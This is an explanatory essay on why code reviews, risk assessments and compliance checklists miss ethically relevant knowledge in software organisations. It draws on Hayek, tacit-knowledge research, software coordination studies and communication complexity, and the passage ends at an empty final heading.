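# Why code reviews, risk assessments and compliance checklists miss ethically relevant knowledge

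## The argument and the ideas behind it

Companies that build software routinely use code reviews, risk assessments, compliance checklists and incident forms to pass information from the people who write a system to the people who approve it. Managers rely on these reporting tools to catch bugs and security holes, as well as ethical problems such as a breach of privacy or the unfair treatment of a group of users.

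Jan Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, argues that these tools run into a basic limit when the information is of the ethical kind. Gogoll is a researcher in behavioural economics and ethics at bidt, a Bavarian institute that studies digitalisation. His paper is a theoretical argument and contains no measurements of its own. It begins from details that a developer may know about a system, and he gives four:

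- A function that checks incoming data silently drops malformed records instead of flagging them.
- A cache (a store of copies that makes a system faster) keeps user data for 72 hours after a deletion request.
- Someone filtered the training data of a machine-learning model in a way that leaves one demographic group underrepresented.
- The fallback logic in a payment system rounds in the company's favour in unusual cases.

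None of these is harmful in itself. Dropping malformed records hardly matters if they come from a weather station that sends a new reading every minute, but if they are medical records, a patient's allergy may disappear from the file without anyone noticing. Whether the cache is a problem depends on what the company promised its users and which privacy laws apply. A skewed training set matters more in a model that allocates medical treatment than in one that recommends films. A rounding rule that costs a customer a fraction of a cent may be trivial or may add up to systematic financial harm, depending on how many payments it affects and whose they are. In each case, the deciding fact is likely to be known by someone other than the developer, such as a product manager, a lawyer or a nurse.

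American grocers have recently faced a real version of the rounding example, because shops have begun to round cash totals as the United States phases out the penny. NGA's *The End of the Penny* (2026), a brief from the grocers' trade association, warns that this could break the rules of SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme, which require shops to treat SNAP customers the same as everyone else. A shop that rounds the price of food for cash customers but not for SNAP customers risks a violation, even if the programmer got the arithmetic right. The brief adds that retailers must cash cheques for the exact amount and that states want tax calculated to the nearest cent, so the same rounding routine can be lawful in one part of a shop's system and unlawful in another. The law can also change while the code stays the same. In November 2026, the country gained new guidelines for cash transactions,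 as CBS News reported in *Trump signs Common Cents Act into law*.

Gogoll's terms describe such cases. Implementation knowledge is knowledge of how a system is built and how it behaves in detail. Contextual knowledge is knowledge of who will use the system, for what purpose, under which laws and with what vulnerabilities. Ethical significance usually comes from a combination of the two, called an ethically relevant relation, and neither part need look troubling alone. Aggregation means bringing together facts that different people hold so that someone can judge them jointly. When aggregation fails, the result is an ethical knowledge gap, in which the organisation as a whole has the knowledge that an ethical decision requires but the person making the decision does not.

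Gogoll thinks principal-agent theory, the standard economic theory of hidden information, fits his cases badly. In that theory, an employee knows something the employer does not and may have reasons to keep quiet, and the usual remedy is better incentives. But the fact about the cache can go unmentioned even when the developer is willing to speak and the manager is willing to listen. Each also lacks knowledge the other has, since the manager who knows about the privacy promise does not know that there is a cache to ask about.

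Three familiar tools should make the connection. In a code review, as Google's engineers describe it, someone other than the author examines a change to the code, often before it enters the shared codebase. A risk assessment, by one definition in the *risk assessment* glossary entry of NIST, the US standards agency, is the process of identifying, estimating and prioritising the risks that operating a system poses to an organisation, individuals and others. A compliance checklist is a fixed list of points that a team works through to show that a system meets a set of requirements. The *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, which AI HLEG, an expert group set up by the European Commission, wrote for developers to assess themselves, covers seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability.

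### Hayek on scattered knowledge

Gogoll starts from a dispute among economists in the first half of the twentieth century over whether a central planning board could run an economy sensibly without market prices. Friedrich Hayek (1945) answered in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the board could never obtain the knowledge it would need.

Hayek granted that a committee of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper earns a living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty, and somebody on a factory floor knows that a machine is standing idle. Such knowledge is scattered among many people, concerns one place, and goes out of date quickly. People can't send it to a central authority as statistics, because compiling a statistic means lumping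 together items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and a decision may depend on those differences. Reporting tools may lose knowledge in the same way. A form with a line for "data retention" has room for the official retention period, but probably not for the fact that one cache lags three days behind it.

Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who has the local knowledge and can learn from prices the little he needs to know about the rest of the economy. Suppose that a source of tin dries up, or that someone finds a profitable new use for tin. The price rises, and manufacturers who use tin cut back without knowing which of the two things happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, and then the prices of substitutes for those substitutes rise too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in roughly the right direction, though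 perhaps only a handful of them know why, and no one has to collect the knowledge in one place.

### The missing signal

Gogoll divides Hayek's argument into five conditions. The first three are that knowledge is dispersed, that it is local and often tacit, and that circumstances keep changing. He finds that these apply strongly to software development. The other two concern the price system and the institutions it needs, such as competition and property rights. These do not hold inside a company, which has no genuine prices for what its departments do for one another.

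Firms do have substitutes for market prices. Budgets show which resources are scarce, and performance indicators summarize how work is going in a few numbers. These are crude next to a market, but they give partial feedback, and a badly coordinated project will eventually run late or over budget. Gogoll argues that ethical harms have no such substitute. A caching decision that violates users' privacy does not raise a price, and a choice of training data that leads to discrimination does not register as a cost, at least until the harm has happened outside the firm and led to a lawsuit, a fine or a newspaper story.

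Companies do put a price on ethical failures in advance when they estimate possible fines, buy insurance and pay for legal departments. But to estimate the expected fine for the 72-hour cache, somebody must already know that the cache exists and that a law or a promise forbids it, so the estimate cannot bring those two facts together.

The comparison with markets needs a more serious qualification, because market prices also leave out moral information, as Herzog (2020) points out in *The epistemic division of labour in markets*. In 2014, British customers of the clothing chain Primark found messages about sweatshop conditions stitched into their purchases. The market had coordinated the supply of the clothes well, but the price gave no information about how people made them. Herzog argues that when buyers can safely consider only the price, it is because other institutions look after the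 rest. Someone who buys yoghurt in a well-regulated country relies on hygiene rules, the agencies that enforce them, and the courts and free press that support both. Herzog calls this an epistemic infrastructure.

Gogoll is still right that firms have no automatic signal of ethical harm, but the contrast with markets is less sharp than his paper suggests, because markets do not produce one either. People had to build the institutions that supply the missing knowledge, often after long political struggles, and the existence of food inspectors shows that they can sometimes succeed. The absence of a price for ethics is therefore an argument against waiting for the right facts to surface by themselves, but not against every deliberate attempt to find them.

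Handing ethical decisions to the developers would not solve the problem either. Hayek advised letting the person on the spot decide and also giving that person the information they lack. With only the first, the developer could decide about the cache but still would not know about the privacy promise.

### The argument in steps

With these pieces in place, the case against reporting tools can be put as four premises:

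1. Much implementation knowledge is tacit. Developers use it without having put it into words, and some of it they could not put into words if they tried.
2. The part that they can put into words is enormous, far more than any reporting tool could take in. Someone has to select.
3. To select the ethically relevant part, a person needs contextual knowledge, and the developer often lacks it.
4. An instruction to "report anything with ethical implications" therefore presupposes the very knowledge that the reports are supposed to bring together.

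The argument rests mainly on the second and third premises, and it needs both. If a system had only twenty details worth mentioning, its developers could report them all and let someone else judge which mattered. If there were too many to report, developers could still pass on the important ones, provided they could tell which those were. The first premise makes the problem worse, but the argument does not depend on it. Each of Gogoll's own four examples fits into a sentence, so difficulty in putting those facts into words is not what kept them from a decision-maker.

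Artificial intelligence may weaken the first two premises. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that very capable AI undermines Hayek's case because it turns local know-how into data that a head office can store and copy, and lets the head office process far more of that data than any human manager could. They suggest that a retailer like Walmart can now learn from its tills what local customers want, which a shopkeeper once knew best. Goldfarb's reply to their chapter, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, observes that much tacit knowledge is held at headquarters, so AI could equally well pass it to people on the spot and strengthen their role. Both pieces deal with economic decisions rather than ethics, but their arguments also bear on Gogoll's problem. An AI system might read the whole codebase and report every cache in it. It might also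 give a developer the legal and commercial background that used to stay with management.

The third premise is harder to undermine. A machine that can list every cache still can't pick out the one that matters without the contextual facts. In an interview with bidt, Gogoll says that AI coding assistants do not understand the social or moral context in which their code will take effect. That is too sweeping for an assistant that has been given the contracts, the user research and the legal advice, although someone has to think to supply them.

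### How strong a conclusion?

Gogoll's wording shifts between two conclusions, one stronger than the other. The stronger is that reporting tools cannot work for ethically relevant knowledge. He comes close to it when he writes that ethical software development is "not merely difficult but structurally blocked" unless an organisation tackles three obstacles at once. These are dispersed knowledge; the interpretive deficit, in which engineers know a fact but lack the categories that would show its ethical side; and credibility attenuation, in which a concern loses force as it passes from one professional role to another. He says a reporting channel alone addresses at most one of these, and he proposes a "translation layer" between developers and decision-makers to address all three.

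The four premises support the weaker conclusion, that reporting tools miss a predictable class of facts, those that look ordinary to the person who holds them and matter only because of something that person does not know. Gogoll writes that no reporting system can capture all the relevant detail, which is surely right, but a tool can miss a great deal and still be worth having. Developers will report some problems, such as a password stored in plain text, because they need no special context to see them. The premises also do not apply to a tool that includes a specific question, such as how long each copy of a user's data survives a deletion request, because a developer can answer it without knowing why it was included. It is still difficult to know which questions to include. Gogoll himself says, in bidt's *All thumbs up*, that there is no checklist for morally good software because software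 and its use are too context-specific. That rules out a complete list but not a useful one. His formal model, which scores the gap as a proportion, also fits the weaker conclusion better.

Another merit of the weaker conclusion is that evidence could count against it. If it is right, the failures of reporting tools should mostly involve details whose importance depends on distant context. Something else explains them if they mostly involve things that the developer clearly recognised as wrong and either kept quiet about or reported to no effect.

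### Developers who know both halves

Gogoll admits that his division between developers who know the code and managers who know the context is an idealisation. A senior engineer who has spent years in one field learns a lot about the customers, the regulations and the past incidents that shaped the present design. They may see at once, without a reporting tool, that a 72-hour cache is a problem.

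Gogoll replies that this knowledge is personal. It depends on one engineer's career and curiosity, and the company loses it when that engineer leaves. It is also tied to a familiar setting, so an engineer who faces a new product line, group of users or set of regulations is back in something close to a junior's position. Gogoll adds that such changes are relatively common in software. He calls relying on veterans to notice things "a gamble on individual virtue".

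Gogoll's reply is sound advice for someone designing an organisation, since a procedure should still work after the best engineer resigns. It is weaker evidence of how wide the gap usually is. If most teams have a veteran who knows the field, ordinary reporting may work well enough most of the time and fail mainly when a company enters a new market or loses key staff. Gogoll gives no figures on how often that happens. He also concedes that developers can acquire contextual knowledge, and that the senior ones did so through repeated contact with colleagues outside engineering.

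## Knowledge that does not get written down

An engineer who knows both the code and the customers may still be unable to put all of that knowledge into a report. Gogoll calls such knowledge tacit, meaning that a developer may have only a practical feel for how the code behaves and no explicit description of it in mind. If so, a blank field on a form won't help much, even if the developer is willing to fill it in. But people use "tacit" for several different situations, and reporting tools work far better in some of them than in others.

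The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples, which Kimble retells in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, is a carpenter driving in a nail. The carpenter concentrates on the nail and is only dimly aware of the hammer, yet that awareness guides the hand in a way the carpenter would find hard to explain. Polanyi thought that even written knowledge depends on such background knowledge, since a map or a formula means nothing to a person who cannot read it.

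Later writers stretched the term "tacit knowledge". Kimble separates knowledge that nobody could put into words from knowledge that somebody could, with some effort. Gourlay, in *'Tacit knowledge'*, reviewed empirical studies and found six different uses of the phrase for individuals alone. In one of them, a person can state the knowledge but a colleague lacks it. Some of the examples come from Boiral's research on environmental management in factories. A foreman knew that the plant was exceeding its permitted dust emissions when he could no longer see the hands of a clock on the far side. A retired worker knew where hazardous waste was buried. Gourlay suggests that people in this position may keep quiet only because nobody has asked them. It is odd to call such knowledge tacit, but an organisation needs it to find out about its own harms.

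### The sapphire measurements

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), the sociologist Harry Collins describes how physicists in Glasgow learned to repeat a measurement that only a group in Moscow had managed, and how written reports were not enough for them to do it.

The physicists were planning a new generation of gravitational-wave detectors. They needed mirrors made of a material whose vibrations die away slowly, because such a material adds less noise to the signal. The more slowly the vibrations die away, the higher the material's quality factor, or Q. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million.

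To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field, and uses a laser to track how the vibration fades. Any energy that leaks into the thread, its clamp or the remaining air makes the Q look lower than it is, so success depends largely on how the crystal hangs.

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of Russian sapphire in Glasgow, and the group worked on it for three weeks with 20 different suspensions, but their best result was around 2×10^7. When they told him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. They still believed him because they had seen how he worked. He returned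 in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and the group spent 90 hours in the laboratory in a week. In mid-June they measured a Q of over 10^8, the first such measurement in the West. A sample grown in America soon gave a similar result, and a member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for only part of the delay. The Cold War had kept Russian and Western physicists apart, and some Western universities did not trust the Moscow results. The Russians also did nothing to correct the impression that they might have special crystals developed for the military. Visits were not the only way to succeed, since an Australian group said in July 1999 that it had replicated the Russian results independently, using tungsten wire.

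### Five obstacles and their remedies

Collins defines tacit knowledge as things that scientists can pass on through personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in words, formulae or diagrams. This includes a good deal that people could easily write down but haven't. He divides the knowledge passed on during a laboratory visit into five kinds, and an organisation would need to respond to each differently.

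Concealed knowledge is what people keep to themselves as a trick of the trade, or leave out because a journal has no space for it. The Glasgow group had been pumping air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before each measurement. Checkhov pumped for half as long and accepted a poorer vacuum until the final run, which let him try many more arrangements. Collins thinks a published paper would be unlikely to mention how someone conducted the trial runs. If people leave knowledge out for lack of space, a better form solves the problem. A longer form won't help when a developer took a shortcut and would rather not admit it. The organisation would have to make honesty safer or more worthwhile.

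Mismatched salience arises because a difficult experiment has countless details that might matter, and two parties attend to different ones. The expert doesn't realise that the newcomer needs to be told something, and the newcomer "does not know the right questions to ask". The length of the thread may be an example. The Glasgow group used threads about as long as those planned for a full-scale detector. Checkhov made his as short as possible so that it was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain the crystal's energy. A drawing in the Moscow group's book showed a short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a simplified diagram.

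Much like Checkhov with his thread, the developer who knows about the 72-hour cache has no reason to think anyone wants to hear about it. More time to complete a form would not change this, but a specific question would, and a conversation might if it reached the subject.

Ostensive knowledge is what a person can show but cannot convey in words or pictures. The Moscow group wrote in their book that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but they could not convey in writing how much to use. Too much made the crystal wobble, and too little could make the thread stick and slip. Checkhov greased a thick Italian thread with lard, wiped it, and hung the crystal from it. He then replaced the thread with a fine Chinese silk one, which rested in the thin track of grease left on the crystal. At other times he ran the silk across the bridge of his nose or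 behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found that only some people had suitable skin, so they wrote entries such as "Fred-greased Russian thread" in their notebooks.

A better form would not capture this kind of knowledge, and a conversation would help only if held in front of the apparatus. The same may be true of some software. A designer may find it hard to describe how confusing a cancellation screen is, but a reviewer who tries to cancel will find out in a minute. The testers at OpenAI who felt that a model was "off" may have had a similar difficulty.

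Knowledge is unrecognised when even the expert doesn't know that a habit matters. A visitor may copy the habit without either of them noticing. Collins partly classes some of what the two groups learned about threads and clamps as unrecognised knowledge, because its importance emerged only as they worked together. A software team, for example, might always empty a certain folder before loading new patient records, unaware that this stops old and new records from merging. The team couldn't report this on a form or in an interview because they don't know it. Only a test or an accident would reveal it, and then anyone could write it down.

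Gourlay objects that calling this knowledge stretches the word, because the Russians didn't know what had made their experiment work. The objection matters here because an ethical knowledge gap exists only if somebody in the organisation already knows the relevant fact. If nobody knows it, the organisation needs to investigate the system, and collecting more reports from staff won't help.

People acquire uncognised knowledge by unconscious imitation and use it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language in acceptable sentences. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether anyone will ever be able to explain all such abilities, so Collins adds the label "uncognisable". Uncognised knowledge played no major part in the sapphire case, and no one could put it in a report.

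A person can report a judgement without being able to explain it. Gourlay describes a nurse who felt that something was wrong with a patient after an operation. The doctor said the vital signs gave no cause for alarm, and the patient later died of complications. Gourlay is cautious about such stories because probably nobody records the hunches that turn out to be wrong. Even so, any incident form can be used to record that an experienced nurse is worried.

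Some of what the Glasgow group learned in person could have been written down. Their leader said that they had learned patience most of all. They used to accept a reading if they got the same Q several times in a morning, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days before he believed a result. Collins therefore proposes that scientists report how hard a result was to get. In his invented example, the first success took 17 months and around 165 runs, and later measurements usually take about seven. Such a note wouldn't teach anyone how to grease a thread, but it might keep them from giving up too early. A software team could likewise record that a system passed a safety test only on the fortieth attempt.

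The comparison with ethics has a limit. The Glasgow physicists knew that they were missing something because their Q was too low, and they could see at once when a change improved it. A team with an ethically troublesome cache has no comparable measurement. The physicists had also trained in the same science as the group they were learning from. Collins says that mismatched salience disappears when the parties watch each other work, but a lawyer who watched a developer set a cache's lifetime might well see nothing worth asking about. People from different professions probably need to explain more to each other than the physicists did.

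### Evidence from software teams

Gogoll cites several studies of software companies to support the claim that developers' knowledge is often tacit. The most quantitative is Ryan and O'Connor's *Acquiring and Sharing Tacit Knowledge in Software Development Teams* (2013). They surveyed 181 people online, in 48 teams at 46 small and medium-sized firms in Ireland and the UK. To measure tacit knowledge, they compared each person's answers to 14 items with experts' answers and combined the scores for each team. They also asked people whether their latest face-to-face conversation of more than 15 minutes with each teammate had achieved its goal, and whether the relationship had improved.

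Teams whose members had better conversations tended to score higher on tacit knowledge, with a correlation of 0.45 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation between tacit knowledge and the amount of contact was only 0.17 and not statistically significant. Tacit knowledge accounted for 10% of the variation in how effective teams considered themselves, beyond what was explained by their interaction and their grasp of who knew what. It had no significant relation to whether they kept to schedule and budget.

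These results fit the idea that people learn from one another by talking, but they don't show that the conversations caused the learning. Only about 9% of the organisations responded, and the teams rated their own performance. More importantly for Gogoll's argument, Ryan and O'Connor deliberately measured "articulable" tacit knowledge, the kind people can put into words. They studied how it spreads within a team, but gaps in ethical knowledge are often between developers and people in quite different jobs. Their measure of effectiveness covered work quality, project goals and reputation, so a team could have scored well even if its software kept data it should have deleted.

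*Knowledge Management Strategies and Processes in Agile Software Development* (2018), a systematic review, includes a study which suggested that tacit knowledge may pass more easily in teams whose members have different roles and backgrounds. This is a modest reason for having a product manager or a lawyer work closer to the developers, though the finding concerns software development in general and not ethics.

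In *Knowledge Management in Distributed Software Development Teams*, Boden, Avram and colleagues (2009) studied two small companies, one with headquarters in Bonn and a branch in Tomsk, Siberia, and the other working between Dublin and Bucharest. They interviewed managers and developers, observed them at work and examined their documents. At the first company, they spent two and a half weeks in Germany and one week in Russia.

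Both firms kept documentation to a minimum. A developer in Tomsk said the documentation "never goes into details on how things are implemented". The Bonn and Tomsk teams exchanged minutes of their weekly meetings, but people found them too thin for following what others were doing. Some German developers still liked to read them, because a brief mention could prompt them to write to a colleague with a question. Visits worked better. One developer recalled that a user-interface design had been slow to explain over the internet but became clear once the two sides sat together and could use gestures.

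The episode most relevant to ethics began when the Tomsk team put up its own homepage, which contained confidential technical information, including the addresses of internal services, and unlicensed copyrighted images. When Bonn demanded the page's removal, the Russians apparently did not understand the legal problem and wrote back, "Why are you starting war on this?" None of the facts were hard to express, since the team had published them. The team seems not to have understood why they mattered, although a Russian developer working in Germany attributed the reaction to a culture of blame in the company.

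Boden and colleagues say that their cases are by no means representative. They draw on earlier literature for the contrast between explicit knowledge, which people can share through databases, and tacit knowledge, which they can share only through personal contact. Their observations illustrate this contrast but do not test it. The website case is a single incident, so it cannot show how often developers overlook the legal or ethical side of a fact they know.

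*Non-Knowledge as a New Lens on Software Engineering* (Krüger, Zerweck and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons why so much knowledge about software remains tacit. Some of it depends on personal experience and skill. But much of the problem is that developers scatter what they know across code comments, issue trackers and mailing lists, restrict access to some of it, and often fail to update documentation that brings them no immediate benefit.

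Krüger and colleagues also examined a proposed change to Marlin, the software that runs many 3D printers. Developers had left 162 comments on it. One developer wondered whether more tests were necessary or the precision was already good enough. Another explained that working out a formula would require data that they could not yet collect. A third discovered a gap in their knowledge only after the printer's behaviour surprised them. The researchers point out that one can identify this last type of gap only in retrospect, which resembles the problem with Collins's unrecognised knowledge. Their paper is a five-page research proposal with examples from one discussion. It does not estimate how common each gap is or address ethics.

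### Unwritable, or merely unwritten?

Economists have long suspected that people call knowledge tacit too readily. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) complained that the term had drifted from its origins and "now obscures more than it clarifies" (quoted in Kimble). They treated codification, or putting knowledge into a form that others can store and exchange, as largely a matter of costs and benefits. On this view, much supposedly tacit knowledge is knowledge that somebody could write down but hasn't, because it didn't seem worth the effort.

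The objection works well against the claim that developers cannot express what they know. In ordinary software, they have already expressed much of it, because a computer can follow only rules that someone has written out. The cache's lifetime is probably a number in a settings file, and a payment system's code has to specify how it rounds. But the consequences of such rules may not be written down. Deleted data may survive for three days because one file sets the cache's lifetime and another fails to clear the cache, without this being written in either file. Similarly, the filter on a set of training data can be explicit while its effect on a demographic group remains unknown until someone counts. Once a developer knows these things, however, as in Gogoll's examples, they can say them.

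Two replies to the economists leave the case against general reporting tools mostly intact. One is that readers need prior knowledge to understand a written fact. Kimble describes Paul Duguid's argument that a message requires a "codebook" to explain it, and that the codebook must either explain itself or rely on another codebook. People escape this regress by drawing on what they already know. A lawyer who comes across a cache lifetime of 259,200 seconds may not recognise it as 72 hours, let alone connect it with a promise to delete data, even though the fact is written down.

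The other reply is that even if the effort of documentation should be weighed against its benefits, it matters who does the weighing. A developer does the work of documenting the cache, while users and the colleagues responsible for privacy get the benefit. The developer also can't estimate that benefit without knowing about the promise. Leaving the fact unwritten may therefore be quite reasonable for the developer, even though the company would gain from having it. Making documentation easier would reduce the developer's work but wouldn't help them estimate the benefit. There are also obstacles other than effort. *Miksi emme onnistu tehokkaassa tiedonhallinnassa?*, Koivisto's thesis on knowledge sharing at an international IT company, reports that social factors such as habits, motivations and decisions hindered sharing notably more often than technical ones.

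The objection mainly weakens Gogoll's first premise, which the argument does not need. In many of his examples, the obstacle is that people differ in what stands out to them as important, not that the knowledge cannot be put into words. This diagnosis is more hopeful, because people can change what others notice. Gourlay mentioned factory workers who unloaded butane and knew about leaks. They did not need training to describe a leak, but they did not understand the significance of leaks until they had safety training.

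Tacit knowledge may be a bigger problem among the people who use a system than among those who build it, where Gogoll thinks it is especially common. A nurse's sense of which patients will misread a screen, or will be too embarrassed to correct an error in their records, may not be written down anywhere. A developer may have to watch the nurse at work to learn it.

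## Too much detail, and changing lines of communication

Even if developers could put everything they know about a system into words, a company would struggle to use the full report. *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (Cataldo and Herbsleb, 2013) gives an idea of how much there would be to report. It examines the records of two large software projects. In the first, 114 developers in eight teams built a data storage system with about 5 million lines of code in 7,737 files. Over 39 months, they completed 8,257 work requests, each for a repair, an improvement or a new feature, and made 67,652 commits, which are saved changes to the code.

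That is about 1,700 commits a month. Spending five minutes on each would take around 145 hours a month, close to a full-time job. A company with 114 developers could afford that, but five minutes is only long enough to spot something plainly wrong. A commit may contain several details, and the reader would have to check each one against every promise, law and group of users it might affect. With 10,000 details and 50 such contextual facts, there are 500,000 pairs to check. AI tools that write code add to the total.

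### Sending everything or asking first

The INDEX problem illustrates why it matters who speaks first. It comes from communication complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how much two parties must tell each other to reach an answer. Real companies exchange knowledge less tidily, so the problem is only an illustration. The mathematics below follows Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015).

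Suppose a developer knows the answers to n yes-or-no questions about a system, such as whether a certain cache keeps data after a deletion request. A manager needs only one of the answers and knows which one, but the developer does not. Each answer takes one bit, the smallest unit of information.

If only the developer may speak, the message has to contain all n bits. When n = 3, there are eight possible sets of answers, but a two-bit message can take only four forms, so at least two different sets must produce the same message. Those two sets differ on at least one question, and if that is the question the manager cares about, the manager will be wrong in one of the two cases. The same reasoning works for any n, because n − 1 bits allow only half as many messages as there are sets of answers.

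Even if some mistakes are allowed, the message must still grow in proportion to n. With 10,000 questions, the developer might send 1,000 answers and leave the manager to guess the rest by tossing a coin. The manager would then be wrong 45% of the time. A better encoding might reduce the errors, but Roughgarden's proof implies that no 1,000-bit message can bring the error rate below one in eight when the answers and the manager's question are random.

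If the manager may speak first, they need to exchange far fewer bits. The manager sends the number of the question, which takes about log2(n) bits for n questions, and the developer replies with one bit. For n = 10,000, the question number takes 14 bits, because 13 bits can number only 8,192 questions, so the total is 15 bits instead of 10,000.

The result assumes that the developer and the manager share the same numbered list of questions, that any combination of answers is possible, and that the developer has no idea which answer matters. A developer who could narrow the list to 100 likely candidates would need to send only those. The model also counts bits, but the main burden is people's time. Ten thousand bits take up less space than a short email, while at a minute per question, a developer would need about 167 hours to work out the 10,000 answers, most of which nobody would need.

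The least realistic assumption is that the manager knows which detail to ask about, because in cases of mismatched salience the manager does not. If the manager did know, a full report might be useful, because the manager could search it for that detail and ignore the rest. The code is already such a report for any person or AI system that knows what to look for.

A manager who cannot name the detail may still know the topic. If the 10,000 questions are sorted into 100 topics of 100 questions each, the manager can pick out "what happens to data after a deletion request" with seven bits, and the developer can send all 100 answers on that topic. The exchange takes 107 bits, about 1% of the full list. This is more realistic, but it works only if the cache is filed under deletion rather than, say, performance. Whoever draws up the topics therefore needs some contextual knowledge.

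### Working out who needs to talk to whom

A manager with a good question also has to find the right person to answer it. Gogoll argues that in software the right person keeps changing, so an organisation cannot decide in advance whom to ask. His evidence comes from *Identification of coordination requirements* (2006), in which Cataldo, Wagstrom and colleagues used a project's automatic records to work out which developers needed to coordinate.

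The method starts with two tables, one listing which developers have changed which files, and the other counting how often developers have changed each pair of files as part of the same piece of work. If developers keep having to change two files together, the files probably depend on each other, and so do the people who maintain them.

Take an invented team of three. Anna works on account deletion, Ben on the cache, and Chloe on both payments and receipts. Past work requests give these counts:

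| Times changed together | Deletion | Cache | Payments | Receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | – | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cache | 4 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Payments | 0 | 1 | – | 6 |
| Receipts | 0 | 2 | 6 | – |

The first step is to add up the rows for each developer's files. Anna has only the deletion row. Chloe has two rows, which add up to 0 for deletion and 3 for the cache. The second step is to check each developer's totals for other developers' files. Anna's total for Ben's file is 4, so they need to coordinate. Chloe's total is 3 for Ben's file and 0 for Anna's, so she needs to coordinate with Ben but not with Anna.

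In matrix notation, the calculation is CR = TA × TD × TAᵀ. TA is the table of task assignments, with a 1 wherever a developer has worked on a file. TD is the table of dependencies between files, and TAᵀ, the transpose of TA, is TA with its rows and columns swapped. The result, CR, has a row and a column for each developer, and any number above zero between two different people means they need to coordinate.

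The researchers then compare these needs with what people do, and call the share of needs that people meet "congruence". If Anna and Ben are in the same team and Chloe is in another, being in the same team meets one of the two needs, so congruence is 0.5. Cataldo and Herbsleb also measured congruence by whether people worked at the same site and, in the storage project, by whether they commented on the same work request or discussed it in a chat channel.

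The method can miss problems like the 72-hour cache because it counts only links that somebody has already acted on. Suppose deleted data survives because nobody thought to change the cache when they changed the deletion routine. The count for that pair would be 0 instead of 4, and the calculation would not show that Anna and Ben need to talk.

### How quickly the needs change

Cataldo, Wagstrom and colleagues described the coordination needs in their 2006 project as highly volatile and found that these needs often crossed team boundaries. In the storage project from the later study, a developer had on average 27.2 coordination needs a month, of which 2.9 had not existed the month before. In the second project, where 380 developers in Europe and India wrote car software, the average was 25.8, with 5.3 of them new.

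About 90% of the coordination needs in the first project and 80% in the second carried over from one month to the next. "Highly volatile" sounds too strong for these averages, although in some months more than 30% of the needs were new. Among new needs that crossed team boundaries, 18% in the storage project and 15% in the car project were between people who had not needed to coordinate with each other in the previous three months. At 2.9 new needs a month, a developer faces about 35 a year, though some may involve former contacts. A list of contacts drawn up at the start of a project would be useful for a while, but someone would have to keep revising it.

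The share of coordination needs that fell within teams declined over time in both projects. This happened even though both companies gave each component of the system to a single team, which should have let people coordinate mostly with their teammates. In the storage project, even the files with the best match scored only 0.42 on this measure, so a typical piece of work on them left more than half of its coordination needs outside the team.

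Cataldo and colleagues found in 2006 that development took less time when people's communication matched their coordination needs. The later study found the same in the car project, after allowing for the size of a change, the developers' experience and other factors. Each kind of congruence had a fairly small effect on its own, but together they were among the three most important factors in each project.

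Cataldo and Herbsleb measured failures by whether developers later had to change a file to fix a defect. In the storage project, they counted defects that appeared after release. Serious faults seldom got that far in the car project, so there they counted defects found in integration and system testing. They compared files with the lowest and highest observed congruence within teams, holding other factors at their average. The estimated probability of failure for files with the highest congruence was 18.6% lower in the storage project and 7.6% lower in the car project. These relative reductions are modest. How closely a file's neighbours depended on one another made a much larger difference, with a reduction of 71.6% in the storage project.

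The studies are observational, so they don't establish that better coordination caused the improvement. Well-run teams may both talk to the right people and write better code. But knowing whom to talk to seems to be a skill that many developers lacked. Only 18 people made half of the modifications in the storage project. Over time, they became good at using chat and the work-request system to reach the people they needed. Their colleagues had the same tools but apparently didn't use them this way.

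More communication is not always better, either. Wagstrom and Herbsleb (2008), in *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence*, studied 5,800 bugs in ten projects belonging to GNOME, a free desktop environment. Developers resolved bugs faster when they had communicated with a larger share of the people they needed to. But when the researchers separated the need to communicate from the amount of communication, more communication was associated with slower repairs, perhaps because hard bugs require more discussion. The result is preliminary, and the model explained only 11% of the variation in repair times, but it does not support the idea that a company can solve the problem by having everyone report more to everyone else.

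### From coordination to ethics

The 2006 findings are better treated as an analogy for ethical coordination, though Gogoll writes that their implication for it "is direct". The calculation covers people who change files, so it leaves out a lawyer, a nurse or a product manager who never touches the code. The studies measured delays and defects, which don't show whether a system treated its users fairly. Ethical failures also lack the early warning that a failed test gives.

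The analogy is still reasonable, because developers who have trouble keeping track of which other developers they depend on are unlikely to find it easier to keep track of relevant people in other professions. A company may have an easier time in one respect, since its privacy lawyer may be the same person for years and its promises to customers may change less often than the links between files. The instability would then be on the developers' side, where the person who knows about this month's cache may not be the one who knew about the last. A company could deal with some of this by giving every developer one permanent contact for privacy questions, but the developer would still have to recognise a privacy question.

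### When the reports pile up

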